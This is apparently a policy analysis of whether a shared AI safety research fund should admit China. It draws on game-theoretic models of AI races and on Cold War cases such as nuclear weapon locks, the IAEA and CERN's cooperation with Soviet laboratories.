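Winning is worth 0 and a disaster is worth −1. Losing falls in between, and the researchers use "enmity" to mean how far below 0 it is. An enmity of 0.3 means that losing is 30% as bad as a disaster, as it might be for a state that dislikes its rival but could tolerate the rival's victory.

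In one of their examples, the leader starts at level 2, the laggard at level 1, and enmity is 0.3. The weaker version has a 5% accident risk, and the researchers vary the risk of the most powerful version each state can build. The first two columns below follow their results, and the last column comes from solving the model with their numbers.

| Accident risk of the most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
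|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both use the weaker version | 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses the weaker version and the laggard waits; if the laggard catches up, both use the most powerful version | 9% |
| 16% | Both always use the most powerful version they can build | 17% |
| 10% | The same | 11% |
| 5% | The same | 5% |

In the model, safety research that cut the accident risk from 22% to 16% would make a disaster more than four times as likely, because both states would stop waiting and deploy the most powerful versions of their AI. Any further safety improvement would then reduce the overall danger, but even at an accident risk of 5%, it would be slightly higher than at 22%. These figures are optimistic because they are based on the least dangerous outcome wherever the model has several stable ones.

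At a higher level of enmity, states deploy the powerful version even when it is more dangerous. Safety research is then more likely to help, because it can't reduce their caution by as much. So it may be better for a fund to share a small safety improvement with a bitter enemy than with a mild rival. This is not a reason to welcome hostility, because in the model lower enmity never increases the risk of disaster and often reduces it.

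The effect of a laggard catching up also depends on enmity and on how well its existing technology works. A state at level 1 can only deploy a version it barely understands. If it would hate to lose and has a decent chance of winning, it may deploy that version despite the risk. The leader may then rush too, to finish the race before the laggard causes a disaster. If the laggard reaches level 2, it can get the same performance from a safer version, so the danger falls.

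However, helping the laggard catch up makes a disaster more likely if the laggard could tolerate losing or has little chance of winning. Such a laggard waits while it is behind, but catching up gives it a reason to deploy.

The model's levels are stages of knowledge and cannot be converted into months. But a country whose AI systems trail the frontier by three to eight months is probably a capable laggard, so the answer for China depends mainly on enmity. If Beijing thinks losing an AI race would be almost as bad as a disaster, it will take risks anyway, and shared safety knowledge should help. Even leaked capability might then make a shared disaster less likely, though Washington would still object to losing its lead. If Beijing could accept second place, a modest safety improvement might tempt it to deploy a system it would otherwise have held back, and leaked capability would add to the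 danger.

Nobody can measure enmity directly, but behaviour gives some clues. Chinese companies release many models with few published safety tests, so they do not seem to be waiting for better safety research before they launch ordinary products, which leaves less room for risk compensation. Risk compensation is a bigger worry where governments are still holding back. Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major military powers have avoided fielding for fear of horrific mistakes. A partial safety improvement might persuade those powers that the weapons were safe enough while a serious risk remained.

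They suggest two ways to avoid this. Researchers could wait to share results until they can reduce the danger substantially, or they could work on making a less powerful version safer, so that states choose it over the riskier one. A fund that publishes every result immediately would find it hard to wait, but it could choose projects that aim to make the less powerful version safer.

In the model, a laggard with almost no chance of winning does not gamble, but it becomes more reckless as it starts to catch up. A leak that helped Russia build its own frontier AI could therefore be more dangerous than a similar leak to China, which is already close. Safety knowledge that did not add to Russia's capabilities would matter much less.

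### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader might also share its less advanced discoveries with a laggard that stops trying to develop the most dangerous technology. Stafford and Trager (2022) examined this bargain in *The IAEA Solution*. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries that have renounced nuclear weapons to use civilian nuclear technology.

In the model, two states make discoveries that may lead to "transformative AI", a breakthrough that decides the race. Nobody knows how many discoveries it will take. In each round, a state chooses whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may cause a failure that harms both states. The leading state then decides how much of its knowledge to share.

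Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, the race resumes. While the deal holds, the leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first, and the laggard gets useful technology that the leader has already tested. Both suffer fewer failures because only one side is experimenting.

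Whether both sides will keep the deal depends on how far the laggard is behind the leader. If ordinary discoveries are not worth much, a laggard that is far enough behind will stop racing whether or not the leader shares its knowledge. If they are worth more, the laggard will always want to do research, so the leader has to decide whether to share knowledge to stop it. The leader won't keep sharing with a distant laggard, because it is too little of a threat, and a close laggard won't give up, because it has too good a chance of winning.

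In one numerical example, both sides accept the bargain only when the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the laggard would rather race, and with a lead of three or more, the leader would rather keep its knowledge to itself. When the researchers lowered the stakes by reducing the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the two sides could not agree whatever the size of the lead, because the leader no longer feared a race enough to share its knowledge to avoid one.

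A leader that wants a laggard to stop its research can sometimes do better by sharing knowledge than by paying cash. A laggard that accepts cash and stops falls further behind every year, until it is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. The laggard can see this coming, so it may refuse the deal at the start. Shared knowledge keeps it close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. Knowledge has this advantage when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably far away, while in other cases only cash works.

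Stafford and Trager also found that some deals still hold when monitoring is poor, though fewer than with full information. This was true in a version where the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research, and in another where the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered. A laggard may decide, for instance, that a small chance of winning in secret is not worth the expense and the risk of an accident that would expose it.

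The paper measures the gap in discoveries, not months, so we can't tell whether a gap of three to eight months is too small, too large or about right. It suggests a practical rule, in which the leader hands over all its research up to a certain date, but choosing the date would be difficult. If the United States shared only research more than a year old, China would already have much of it or something similar. To be worth having, the offer would need to include work only a few months old, which American companies and the government have the strongest reasons to protect.

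China would also have to accept that the United States would reach the breakthrough first, but Beijing has rejected even a general slowdown in AI. A safety fund does not require any such concession, and a fund that publishes all its results has nothing to withhold from a member that breaks its commitments. A fund could support such a bargain only by reserving some valuable knowledge for members and making access depend on their restraint.

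States sometimes accept help with one technology in return for giving up another, as they did under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But Stafford and Trager cite mixed evidence on the results. Some studies found that countries that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue weapons, though one of these studies also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. A fund that helped China without getting a clear commitment in return could encourage dangerous AI development without the restraint associated with a treaty.

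### Telling each side how close the other is

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines what happens when states gain a different kind of knowledge, about each other's capabilities. They might gain it if a shared fund tested both countries' unreleased models.

In their model, each of the two states starts with some capability and chooses how much of it to give up for safety. A state with a capability of 1.2 that chooses a safety level of 0.8 enters the race with a performance of 0.4. If it wins, it deploys the technology and has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. A lower safety level would improve its chance of winning but make a disaster more likely if it won.

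The temptation to cut corners depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. With a decisiveness of 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning. With a decisiveness of 10, the same lead gives it a 73% chance, so it has much more to gain from cutting corners.

States that learn they are far ahead of or behind a rival have less reason to compete, while states that learn they are close may cut corners to get ahead. When decisiveness is high, the second effect can dominate, making public information more dangerous than secrecy. Public information is safer at lower decisiveness, and in the main example the change comes at a decisiveness of about 6.

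The danger of a close race is clearest when even the smallest lead guarantees victory. If both states know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.9, the leader can be completely safe at a gap of 0.9, but it accepts a 50% chance of disaster at a gap of 0.45 and a 90% chance at 0.09.

History suggests that accurate information about a rival can either slow a race or speed it up, although the researchers chose these cases as illustrations and they do not prove the theory. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and America hurried to build more. By 1961 America had learned that it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have slowed that race. In space, the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October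 1957 correctly showed the United States that it had a close rival, and America sped up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later.

Anyone can already estimate the gap between American and Chinese AI from public models, so a fund would reveal little by testing those, but tests of unreleased models could reveal much more. If they showed that the two countries were closer than they thought, the results could encourage recklessness if both believed that a small lead would be decisive, or might calm them if progress still seemed uncertain. A fund could limit the risk of recklessness by sharing its test methods and letting each country decide whether to reveal its scores.

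In the original model, only the winner's safety matters, but either side could cause an AI accident. Emery-Xu and colleagues also examined races in which the loser's choices matter. States are less careful in these races, because each must give up some of its chance of winning for safety that partly benefits its rival. When neither state knows its own capability and enmity is 0.9, a state chooses up to 45% less safety if both sides' choices matter equally than if only the winner's matter.

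A more encouraging result for a shared fund is that risk falls, or at least does not rise, when states expect a disaster to harm them more. Research that convinced both governments that an AI accident would be worse than they had thought should therefore make them more careful, whereas the research in the electricity example made a dangerous choice look more attractive. For this reason, tests that expose dangers may be safer to share than methods that partly remove them, as long as the tests do not reveal too much about how to cause harm.

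### What the United States shared about nuclear weapons

All three models leave out the possibility that a state could decide to share safety knowledge but be unable to convey it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied this problem in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) by comparing four cases in which the United States could have helped another country make its nuclear weapons safer.

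| Country and period | Type of safety method | Did the United States share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Basic locks | Yes |
| China, 1990–99 | Complex methods | No |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex methods | Yes |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex methods | No |

Permissive action links are locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without the right code. The idea is simple enough to explain in conversation, so Soviet engineers could learn that such locks existed, and why the Americans wanted them, without seeing the inside of an American warhead. They could then design their own.

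More complex methods are harder to pass on. A safety device built deep into a warhead has to fit that warhead's design, so an adviser may need to know how the recipient's weapon works and may reveal something about American weapons in return. Some of the knowledge is tacit, such as a feel for which solutions are reliable. Ding found that sharing complex methods therefore depends on ongoing contact between technical experts, who need time to learn what they can safely discuss and whether they can trust each other.

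In 1988, American and Soviet weapons scientists worked side by side to measure each other's nuclear explosions. By the time the American and Russian governments agreed to exchange information on warhead safety in 1994, many of the people involved already knew one another. American experts had no comparable relationship with weapons designers in China or Pakistan.

The recipients were also distrustful, fearing that American technology might contain hidden flaws. Pakistani officials worried about a secret switch that would let the United States disable their weapons. A government with this fear will want its own experts to understand the design before installing it, which makes the exchange more demanding and could expose more secrets.

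Hostility between governments does not by itself explain the four decisions. The United States shared the idea of the locks with the Soviet Union around the time of the Cuban missile crisis, when the two countries came close to war. It withheld complex methods from China three decades later, though relations were far less dangerous.

Four cases are a small sample, and they differed in other ways. After the Soviet collapse, the United States was desperate to keep Russian weapons out of the wrong hands, and its relations with Moscow were unusually warm. Pakistan was not one of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so helping it with its weapons raised legal problems that did not arise with China. Comparing Russia with China is therefore more useful, although there too the effects of technical contact are hard to separate from those of politics.

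The cases also provide little evidence about risk compensation, because they show when the United States was willing and able to help, not how the recipients behaved afterwards. A country with dependable locks might keep more weapons ready for use, which could cancel some of the benefit. Under the model by Stafford and colleagues, the Soviet Union of 1961–63 was a good candidate for help because it was a bitter rival that had already deployed nuclear weapons. But the American decision to share does not prove that sharing made both sides safer.

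China's later nuclear history suggests that it also matters what the contact is about. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) reports that scientific cooperation began after the political opening of the early 1970s and soon included nuclear science, nuclear power, and civil nuclear safety and security. China started late in all of these fields and was eager to learn. Washington still did not share complex warhead-safety methods with China in the 1990s, so general scientific contact may not be enough for the most sensitive work.

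Some contact survived without a close official relationship. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes technical projects that Stanford University ran with nuclear experts in China from 2014 to 2020. One main subject was protection against nuclear and radiological terrorism, which threatens both the United States and China. The two countries can work on that protection without explaining their warheads to each other.

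Official contact has been more fragile. China and the United States jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but strategic competition has since derailed their official work on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear threats. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026. Such meetings can maintain relationships, but they involve much less cooperation than engineers solving a technical problem together.

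China is capable of good safety practice. In a profile by Schmidt Sciences, Ding describes its record in civil aviation and nuclear power as "remarkable" and says it often leads the world on safety measures in these fields. Chinese engineers in both industries have worked with foreign suppliers and inspectors for decades. That may have helped, but domestic regulation and the fear of a public disaster could matter just as much.

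### How far the nuclear comparison goes

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the history of the locks to AI. It mainly argues that the United States may again want a competitor to be safer, for America's own sake, and that contact between experts now could make cooperation possible later. It also warns against helping China advance its AI capabilities, and suggests it may be safer to avoid technical subjects and discuss incident reporting or procedures for managing risk.

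This is sensible advice for a first step. Incident reporting resembles the basic locks, because one side can explain a useful idea without showing the other how its systems work. But a fund that never moved beyond such subjects might not build the relationships that complex methods require. Ding's cases suggest that experts need to work together on technical problems before an urgent one arises. Open research on verification could give them practice, since each side would have to look for flaws in the other's work.

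The fear of hidden flaws also applies to AI, since a Chinese company might distrust an American monitoring program much as Pakistan distrusted American devices. But published software is easier to inspect than a finished warhead component, which foreign experts could hardly examine without learning its designers' secrets.

Safety knowledge is in some ways easier to share for AI than for nuclear weapons. American and Chinese researchers already write some AI safety papers together, so a fund would not have to start from no contact, as American weapons designers would have had to do in Pakistan. Chinese developers have also used some published methods without help from their inventors, so sharing complex methods does not always require a formal exchange.

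Other differences between AI and nuclear weapons make sharing safety knowledge riskier. Some AI safety methods make a model more useful as well as better behaved, whereas a lock on a nuclear weapon does not make the explosion larger. Companies want people to use AI systems every day, while governments hope never to use their nuclear weapons. If a safety method makes a system acceptable to more customers, deployment could grow quickly and cancel some of the safety gain. Companies also compete with others in their own country, so an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not remove all the pressure to neglect safety.

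AI also changes much faster. The idea behind a weapon lock could remain useful for decades, but a method for monitoring today's AI agents may fail on models released next year, so a single transfer of knowledge would soon lose its value. Letting a rival's researchers work inside funded projects may therefore improve safety more than giving the rival a vote or early access to papers, because researchers from both sides could keep adapting their methods together. It also carries more risk of leaks, which is a reason to begin with work that both sides could publish.

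Russian weapons scientists once had a close working relationship with Americans that Chinese weapons scientists lacked, but Russia has no frontier AI that a similar exchange could make safer. China does, and its AI researchers have more contact with foreign colleagues than Russia's do. A fund that wanted to copy the Russian exchange would therefore do better to try it with Chinese AI researchers, though it could not assume that contacts made through ordinary academic work would survive a political crisis.

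## What did Soviet membership do to the IAEA?

The Soviet Union made the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) slow and quarrelsome for about six years, then helped to make it effective. It held the same seat throughout, but its view of its own interests changed. The case therefore shows that an international agency can function when its main sponsor's chief rival is a member, but it does not show that membership wins the rival over.

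The IAEA promotes civilian nuclear technology and carries out inspections, called safeguards, to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The fullest account of its early politics is Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. Fischer helped negotiate the agency's founding Statute and worked there until 1981. The agency published his book, so he may be too kind to it, but he is frank about its early failures.

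### How Moscow came to join

President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA to the United Nations in December 1953. Under his plan, governments with nuclear stockpiles would give some of their fissile material, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, to an international bank that would supply it for peaceful uses. Over time, the deposits would leave both superpowers with too little for a decisive nuclear attack.

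The Soviet government at first dismissed the plan and wanted all sides to renounce nuclear weapons immediately. Its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, also objected that the plan would spread weapon-grade material around the world. The Americans could answer only that ways to prevent this could be found. An American negotiator later recalled telling his Secretary of State that Molotov understood the technology better than the Secretary did. Molotov had identified the nuclear equivalent of a capability externality, and events later supported him. In 1974 India set off a nuclear explosion with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use and that was not under IAEA safeguards.

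On 1 May 1954, the United States told the Soviet Union that it would create the IAEA with or without Soviet participation. It then began drafting a statute with Britain, France, Canada and four other countries that produced uranium. The group planned to set up the agency first and invite other countries later. In July 1955, the Soviet Union agreed to join the talks.

The negotiating group then grew from eight countries to 12, adding the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India, and kept the structure of the earlier draft. In October 1956, 81 countries approved the Statute, which came into force the following July. A committed group had settled the main rules and the Soviet Union accepted most of them, which is close to what Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would advise.

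America's readiness to go ahead alone may have helped persuade Moscow to join, since a boycott would have let the United States dominate civilian nuclear cooperation. But relations had been improving anyway since Stalin's death in 1953, and the two powers were competing for other countries' support. The Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019) summarises research by Jeff Colgan and Nicholas Miller, who found that Soviet criticism shamed the United States into sharing nuclear technology, and that Moscow then tried to outdo it with its own programme.

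An allied AI fund that published its results would put less pressure on China to join, because it would not control anything comparable to the scarce uranium and new technology that the IAEA's founders expected their agency to supply.

### Seats and vetoes

The Statute gave most of the power to a Board of Governors with 23 members, and no country had a veto. The Soviet Union had a seat as long as it remained one of the five most advanced nuclear countries, and the rules guaranteed Eastern Europe three seats in all.

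The budget needed a two-thirds majority, so eight of the 23 governors could block it if all of them voted. The Soviet Union wanted to raise the requirement to three quarters, which would have let six governors block it, but the other countries refused. Moscow and its Eastern European allies could therefore delay the budget only if they found at least five more votes.

Moscow did better on enforcement. At its suggestion, the Statute required the agency to refer questions of international security to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union could therefore block any punishment by the Council, though it could not stop the Board from finding that a country had broken the rules.

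Other countries besides the Soviet Union also wanted weaker inspections. India led the resistance during the drafting, and France, an American ally, joined it in opposing safeguards on natural uranium. France wanted its own nuclear weapons and resented American efforts to stop it. A fund that admitted only allies could have similar disagreements if one of them thought the rules would hold back its AI industry.

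### Who paid, and in what currency

Assessed contributions, one of the agency's two main sources of money, were compulsory for every member and covered staff, meetings and inspections. The Statute left the scale for dividing them among members to be worked out later, and the officials who prepared the first budget could follow the UN's scale. They proposed $3,465,000 for 1958, so a country with a 10% share would have owed $346,500.

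A member could not choose which projects its assessed contribution funded, and it lost its vote if it fell two years behind. But the voting rule was easy to satisfy, because a member could recover its vote by paying all its older debts plus one dollar towards the earlier of the two years, according to the IAEA's *Status of Financial Contributions to the Agency* (1974).

Voluntary contributions paid for most technical assistance, such as training, equipment and visiting experts. The target for these contributions in 1958 was only $250,000. The agency's assistance to developing countries grew from about $2.3 million in 1961 to $24.4 million in 1981, so the form of donors' contributions came to matter much more.

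Soviet roubles could not be exchanged for other currencies, so a contribution in roubles was worth less than it appeared, because it could buy only what the Soviet Union would sell. For example, in 1953 Moscow pledged 4 million roubles, officially worth $1 million, to the UN's general programme of technical assistance, which was separate from the IAEA. *Aide Memoire on USSR Participation in the Expanded Programme of Technical Assistance* (1956) records Moscow's condition that the UN use the money only for assistance granted by the Soviet Union.

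A voluntary contribution to the IAEA in the same roubles could have paid for a Soviet instructor or instrument, but not for a French one that suited the project better. Such contributions can also give the donor influence. *Ruble Lever* (2024), a study of Soviet money in the UN system, describes a UN-funded study tour, organised with help from a Soviet state committee, that promoted socialist economic models.

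An AI safety fund could face a similar problem even with a convertible currency, if a member insisted that its money be spent in its own country. Suppose China gave the imaginary $500 million fund $50 million on condition that Chinese institutions spend it. If the board found only $30 million worth of good Chinese projects, it would have to leave $20 million unused or lower its standards.

The United States pledged 5,000 kg of uranium-235 to the agency, while the Soviet Union pledged 50 kg and Britain 20 kg. The United States also gave $600,000 for a laboratory near Vienna, which the Soviet Union strongly opposed. The Soviet Union generally tried to keep the agency's budget and responsibilities small, so its membership may have cost the agency some money as well as bringing some in.

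Russia's later voluntary support has been modest and partly in kind. Rosatom, the state nuclear company, promised $1.8 million in cash and services worth 109.5 million roubles over three years (Engineering News, *Rosatom to aid IAEA in developing atomic infrastructures in new nuclear countries*). For 2021–23 the Russian government approved up to €2 million a year for technical cooperation and about €229,000 a year for safeguards (TASS, *Russia to forward up to 2 million euro annually to IAEA fund*). Similar contributions to an AI fund would cover one or two average grants a year, too little to be a strong reason to admit Russia.

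### Six bad years

The IAEA's Board met 84 times in about its first nine months. It spent 25 of its early meetings debating whether to recruit the first staff for the safeguards division, although the members had already approved the division. Ralph Bunche, a senior UN official, remarked that the Cold War was fiercer at the IAEA than at the UN.

The United States shared the blame, because it insisted that Sterling Cole, an American congressman, run the agency when many delegations had expected a neutral scientist. The Soviet Union recorded its objection without forcing a vote, and apparently got a Czechoslovak chairman of the Board in return. When Cole's term ended in 1961, the Soviet Union first wanted a director from the socialist countries and then backed an Indonesian. The members chose Sigvard Eklund, a Swede, by 46 votes to 16. The Soviet delegate walked out and announced that he would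 not answer Eklund's letters.

Soviet officials also attacked safeguards, which they called a spider's web that capitalists had designed to hold back poorer countries. They could not stop the majority from starting inspections, but progress was slow. In 1959 the Board agreed to apply safeguards to three tons of Canadian uranium for Japan, and in 1961 it approved basic rules for research reactors. The agency carried out its first inspection in 1962, according to the Arms Control Association's review of *Inspectors for Peace*, a book by the historian Elisabeth Roehrlich. Progress was also slow because negotiators had struggled to specify how inspections would work in practice, and because developing countries suspected the great powers of trying to keep the benefits of nuclear technology for themselves.

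The IAEA's most serious setback came from the United States, its main sponsor. By the end of 1959 the United States had signed nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries, which therefore had little need to get material through the IAEA. The United States also accepted inspections by EURATOM, the nuclear agency of six Western European countries, as a substitute for the IAEA's.

Soviet membership was one reason nuclear deals bypassed the IAEA. The agency had to serve all its members, and many in Congress preferred direct deals that kept American material away from the Soviet bloc. There were other reasons too. Buying directly from a manufacturer was simpler, and the IAEA did not yet have an effective inspection system. Still, an AI fund that admitted China could be bypassed in the same way. The American government might remain a member but send its best researchers and most of its money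 elsewhere.

### Why cooperation began

In 1963 the Soviet Union dropped its opposition to safeguards. It had tried to shun Eklund, but it came to support him for four further terms. He often left difficult questions for the Americans and Soviets to settle between themselves, and the Board soon needed only two main sessions a year, each lasting two or three days.

The cooperation produced its most important result in 1970, when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force. The treaty required members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their civilian nuclear material, and the agency agreed on a new inspection system for this in less than a year. The Wilson Center's *Inspectors for Peace*, which introduces Roehrlich's book, describes the IAEA as mainly a scientific and technical body until then.

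The best explanation for the change is that both superpowers wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. France had tested one in 1960, China followed in 1964, and there was talk of West Germany and Italy acquiring them too. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had also shown both governments how dangerous their rivalry was. Inspections of other countries could keep down the number of nuclear powers with little sacrifice by the United States or the Soviet Union, whose own weapons would not be inspected.

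In a less flattering version of this argument, Colgan and Miller say the superpowers cooperated on the agency to protect their dominance over weaker states. Both versions fit the fact that the strictest rules applied to other countries.

Roehrlich instead argues mainly that promoting nuclear technology helped the agency succeed, according to a contributor to RJISSF's *Roundtable 15-24*. The prospect of training and equipment may well have kept developing countries in an organisation whose inspectors they distrusted. It explains the Soviet change less convincingly, because the agency had offered these benefits from the beginning.

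Fischer also describes a "spirit of Vienna", the friendly relations between delegates who had known each other for years. Many of them were scientists who ran their countries' nuclear programmes and met in private. This probably made cooperation easier once governments wanted it. But several of these delegates had taken part in the earlier quarrels, so friendship alone cannot explain why the quarrels ended.

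Moscow still set limits on what it would accept. A Soviet government resolution of May 1966 (USSR Council of Ministers, *On the accession of the USSR to the Agreement*) provided for joining the agreement on the IAEA's legal privileges and immunities, which the Board had approved seven years earlier. But it instructed diplomats to reject the World Court's compulsory jurisdiction.

### Did it matter that Moscow was already a member?

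If shared interests produced the cooperation, the Soviet Union might have waited until 1963 to join, and the agency would have avoided six bad years. A dispute over EURATOM suggests that joining late would have been harder than it sounds.

In 1965 the United States proposed that the future Non-Proliferation Treaty accept either IAEA inspections or equivalent ones, clearly meaning EURATOM's. The Soviet Union refused because it saw EURATOM as a group of NATO countries inspecting themselves. Under the compromise, EURATOM members without nuclear weapons had to accept IAEA safeguards but could negotiate the terms together.

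Moscow would probably have distrusted an IAEA that eight Western-aligned countries had founded and run alone. Because the Soviet Union helped write the Statute and sat on the Board from the start, both superpowers had an inspection agency they could accept when they needed one. This is a good argument for bringing China into verification research early, even if its participation seems to achieve little for several years. It is a weaker argument for giving China a vote on other safety research, which is useful even when a rival government distrusts the people who produced it.

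### China stayed out, and the United States walked out

Mainland China was absent from the agency for its first 26 years. The Soviet Union argued from the start that the communist government in Beijing should represent the country, but the United States had enough votes to keep the seat for the government in Taiwan. The two sides repeated the argument at every annual conference until December 1971, when the Board recognised Beijing. China then waited until 1983 to apply and joined in 1984, almost 20 years after becoming a nuclear power.

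China's absence did not prevent the IAEA from building its inspection system, because the inspectors' main task was to check countries without nuclear weapons. An AI safety fund could not ignore China so easily, because China has developers near the frontier. China's 12-year wait before joining the IAEA suggests that if a fund excluded China now and invited it later, China might not accept quickly.

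After recognising Beijing, the IAEA ended its technical projects in Taiwan in 1972 but kept inspecting the island's nuclear material, with Beijing's tacit consent. An AI fund with China as a member would need a similar arrangement to work with Taiwan's chip engineers, and Beijing might be less willing to allow grants than it was to allow inspections.

The most dramatic departure was that of the United States. In June 1981 Israel bombed a research reactor in Iraq that was under IAEA safeguards. The agency's members suspended technical assistance to Israel, and the following year Arab governments asked the annual conference to reject the Israeli delegation's credentials. Both houses of the US Congress had already called for the United States to boycott any UN body that rejected Israel's credentials and to withhold its regular contribution.

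The first vote was a tie. The delegate from Madagascar then said he had been present and wanted his vote counted, and the proposal passed by one vote. The American and British delegations walked out. The United States suspended its participation in the agency until 1983.

An allied fund could face the same kind of crisis. The dispute over Israel and Iraq led the United States, the agency's leading founder, to withdraw, while the Soviet Union stayed. If one government supplied 40% of the hypothetical fund's $500 million a year, its departure would remove $200 million, whether or not China was a member.

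### Safety research is a harder test

Hostile powers shared a board, a staff and a compulsory budget at the IAEA for decades. But the superpowers never pooled research there on their own most dangerous technology, so the IAEA is not evidence that rivals will do so.

Eisenhower's plan to shrink the American and Soviet stockpiles failed. Fischer recalled in *Looking back* that when the agency opened, none of the four main tasks Eisenhower had in mind for it looked likely to be achieved soon. Between 1952 and 1960, the American arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads to 18,700 and the Soviet arsenal from 50 to 1,700. The United States and Britain later offered to open their civilian plants to inspectors, but the agency could afford to inspect only a few of them, and the two countries' weapons remained closed to inspection.

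The United States and China would be both the sponsors and the main subjects of a shared AI fund's work. The closest match to the IAEA would be a joint programme to keep dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists or more countries. The two governments might agree on that more easily, but it would do little to make their own companies' systems safer.

The IAEA's record on reactor safety shows more directly how membership affects the adoption of safety practices, and it is discouraging. The agency wrote safety standards, but they were binding only on projects that it assisted. Governments with advanced nuclear industries tended to regard this work as a service for developing countries and kept the agency at a distance. The Soviet Union had been a member for almost 29 years when its reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986. Governments gave the IAEA a much larger role in safety only after the accident.

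Membership of the IAEA, which sets international standards for nuclear safety, did not restrain Russia in Ukraine either. Russia had been a member since the Soviet collapse, but its troops took control of the Chernobyl site on the first day of the 2022 invasion and of the working nuclear plant at Zaporizhzhia on 4 March.

Giving China a seat on an AI fund's board would therefore be a poor substitute for a specific promise. If the fund wanted membership to change what Chinese developers do, it would have to ask the Chinese government to require certain safety tests of them. The IAEA never asked the Soviet Union for a similar commitment on Soviet reactors.

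## What happened to research bodies that East and West shared?

Research bodies that East and West shared during the Cold War often lasted for decades and did useful science. Political quarrels hurt them more than any known leak. Cooperation was easiest to sustain when each side had its own laboratory and the two worked together by agreement. A body that relied on one government for much of its money or work struggled when that government lost interest.

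In these bodies, rivals paid for work together or shared the results, which makes them closer to an AI safety fund than the IAEA, whose inspectors mainly checked countries other than the two superpowers. CERN is the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, studies problems such as energy supply and pollution. The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research. INTELSAT ran communications satellites, and ITER is building an experimental fusion reactor in France.

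Five selected cases cannot establish a general rule. All five bodies opened, so the selection excludes proposals that failed before that point. The bodies also mostly did civilian work that governments already considered fairly safe to share.

| Body | Who paid | Who decided | What leaked, or what people feared | What it produced | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN and its Soviet partners | Each side paid for its own laboratory | Each laboratory, through agreements | Western electronics and computers | Joint physics experiments | CERN cut ties with Russia in 2024, but not with Dubna |
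| IIASA | At first, a third each from the US and the Soviet Union | A council that either bloc could block | Spying by staff | Studies of energy, food and the environment | Still running; Washington stopped paying for most of the 1980s |
| ISTC | Mainly the US, the EU and Japan | A board of funders and host countries | Weapons skills, and aid to weapons institutes | Over 4,500 projects | Russia left in 2015; the centre moved to Kazakhstan |
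| INTELSAT | Members, according to their use | Votes weighted by investment | Better military communications, missile technology | A global satellite network | Became a private company in 2001 |
| ITER | The EU pays almost half, six others about 9% each | A council of all seven members | Industrial know-how, which members share by design | A reactor, still under construction | Still running, with Russia and China |

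### Two laboratories and an agreement

Eleven western European countries and Yugoslavia founded CERN in 1954. At a conference in Geneva the following year, the Soviet delegation asked informally about joining. CERN turned it down, probably because it had decided not to admit new members for at least two years. Hof, Panoutsopoulos and Silva Neto found in *Competing for Collaboration on Particle Accelerators in the Multipolar Cold War World* that Soviet officials also had doubts. The ministry in charge of nuclear weapons believed the United States was behind CERN. It warned that paying for the laboratory would not guarantee access to it in a crisis, and proposed an eastern institute that could exchange scientists with CERN.

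Eleven socialist states founded the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow, in March 1956. China was one of them but left in the mid-1960s as its relations with the Soviet Union broke down. An AI fund limited to allies could also lose a member if they quarrelled.

Cooperation between CERN and Dubna began on a small scale. Three Dubna physicists arrived at CERN in 1960 for six months, and two CERN researchers later went to Dubna for the same length of time. The two sides did much more together at Serpukhov, south of Moscow, where the Soviet Union was building the world's most powerful particle accelerator. It reached 76 billion electronvolts (GeV) in October 1967, while CERN's most powerful accelerator reached 28.

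CERN's physicists wanted to use the Soviet machine, and Soviet physicists wanted CERN's advanced instruments. In July 1967 they agreed that CERN would supply equipment to extract and sort the particles, and that mixed teams would run experiments. Physics Today's *CERN‐Serpukhov Collaboration Yields Data on Particle Yields* (1969) reported the first results and noted that Western and Soviet scientists had never before worked together on an instrument to which both had contributed equipment.

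The equipment raised the risk of advanced technology leaking to the Soviet bloc. Western governments restricted such exports through a committee known as CoCom. CERN's shipment included 22 commercial components from six Western countries, so CERN had to ask their governments for permission. The European governments agreed, but the United States refused to release a laser and some similar equipment, and the Serpukhov staff had to find a replacement.

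*Investigating CERN's Science Diplomacy in the Midst of the Cold War* describes a more serious dispute between London and Washington, involving the CIA, over British computers for Serpukhov. Allies could have a similar dispute over an AI fund if one would let Chinese grantees use a certain chip and another would not.

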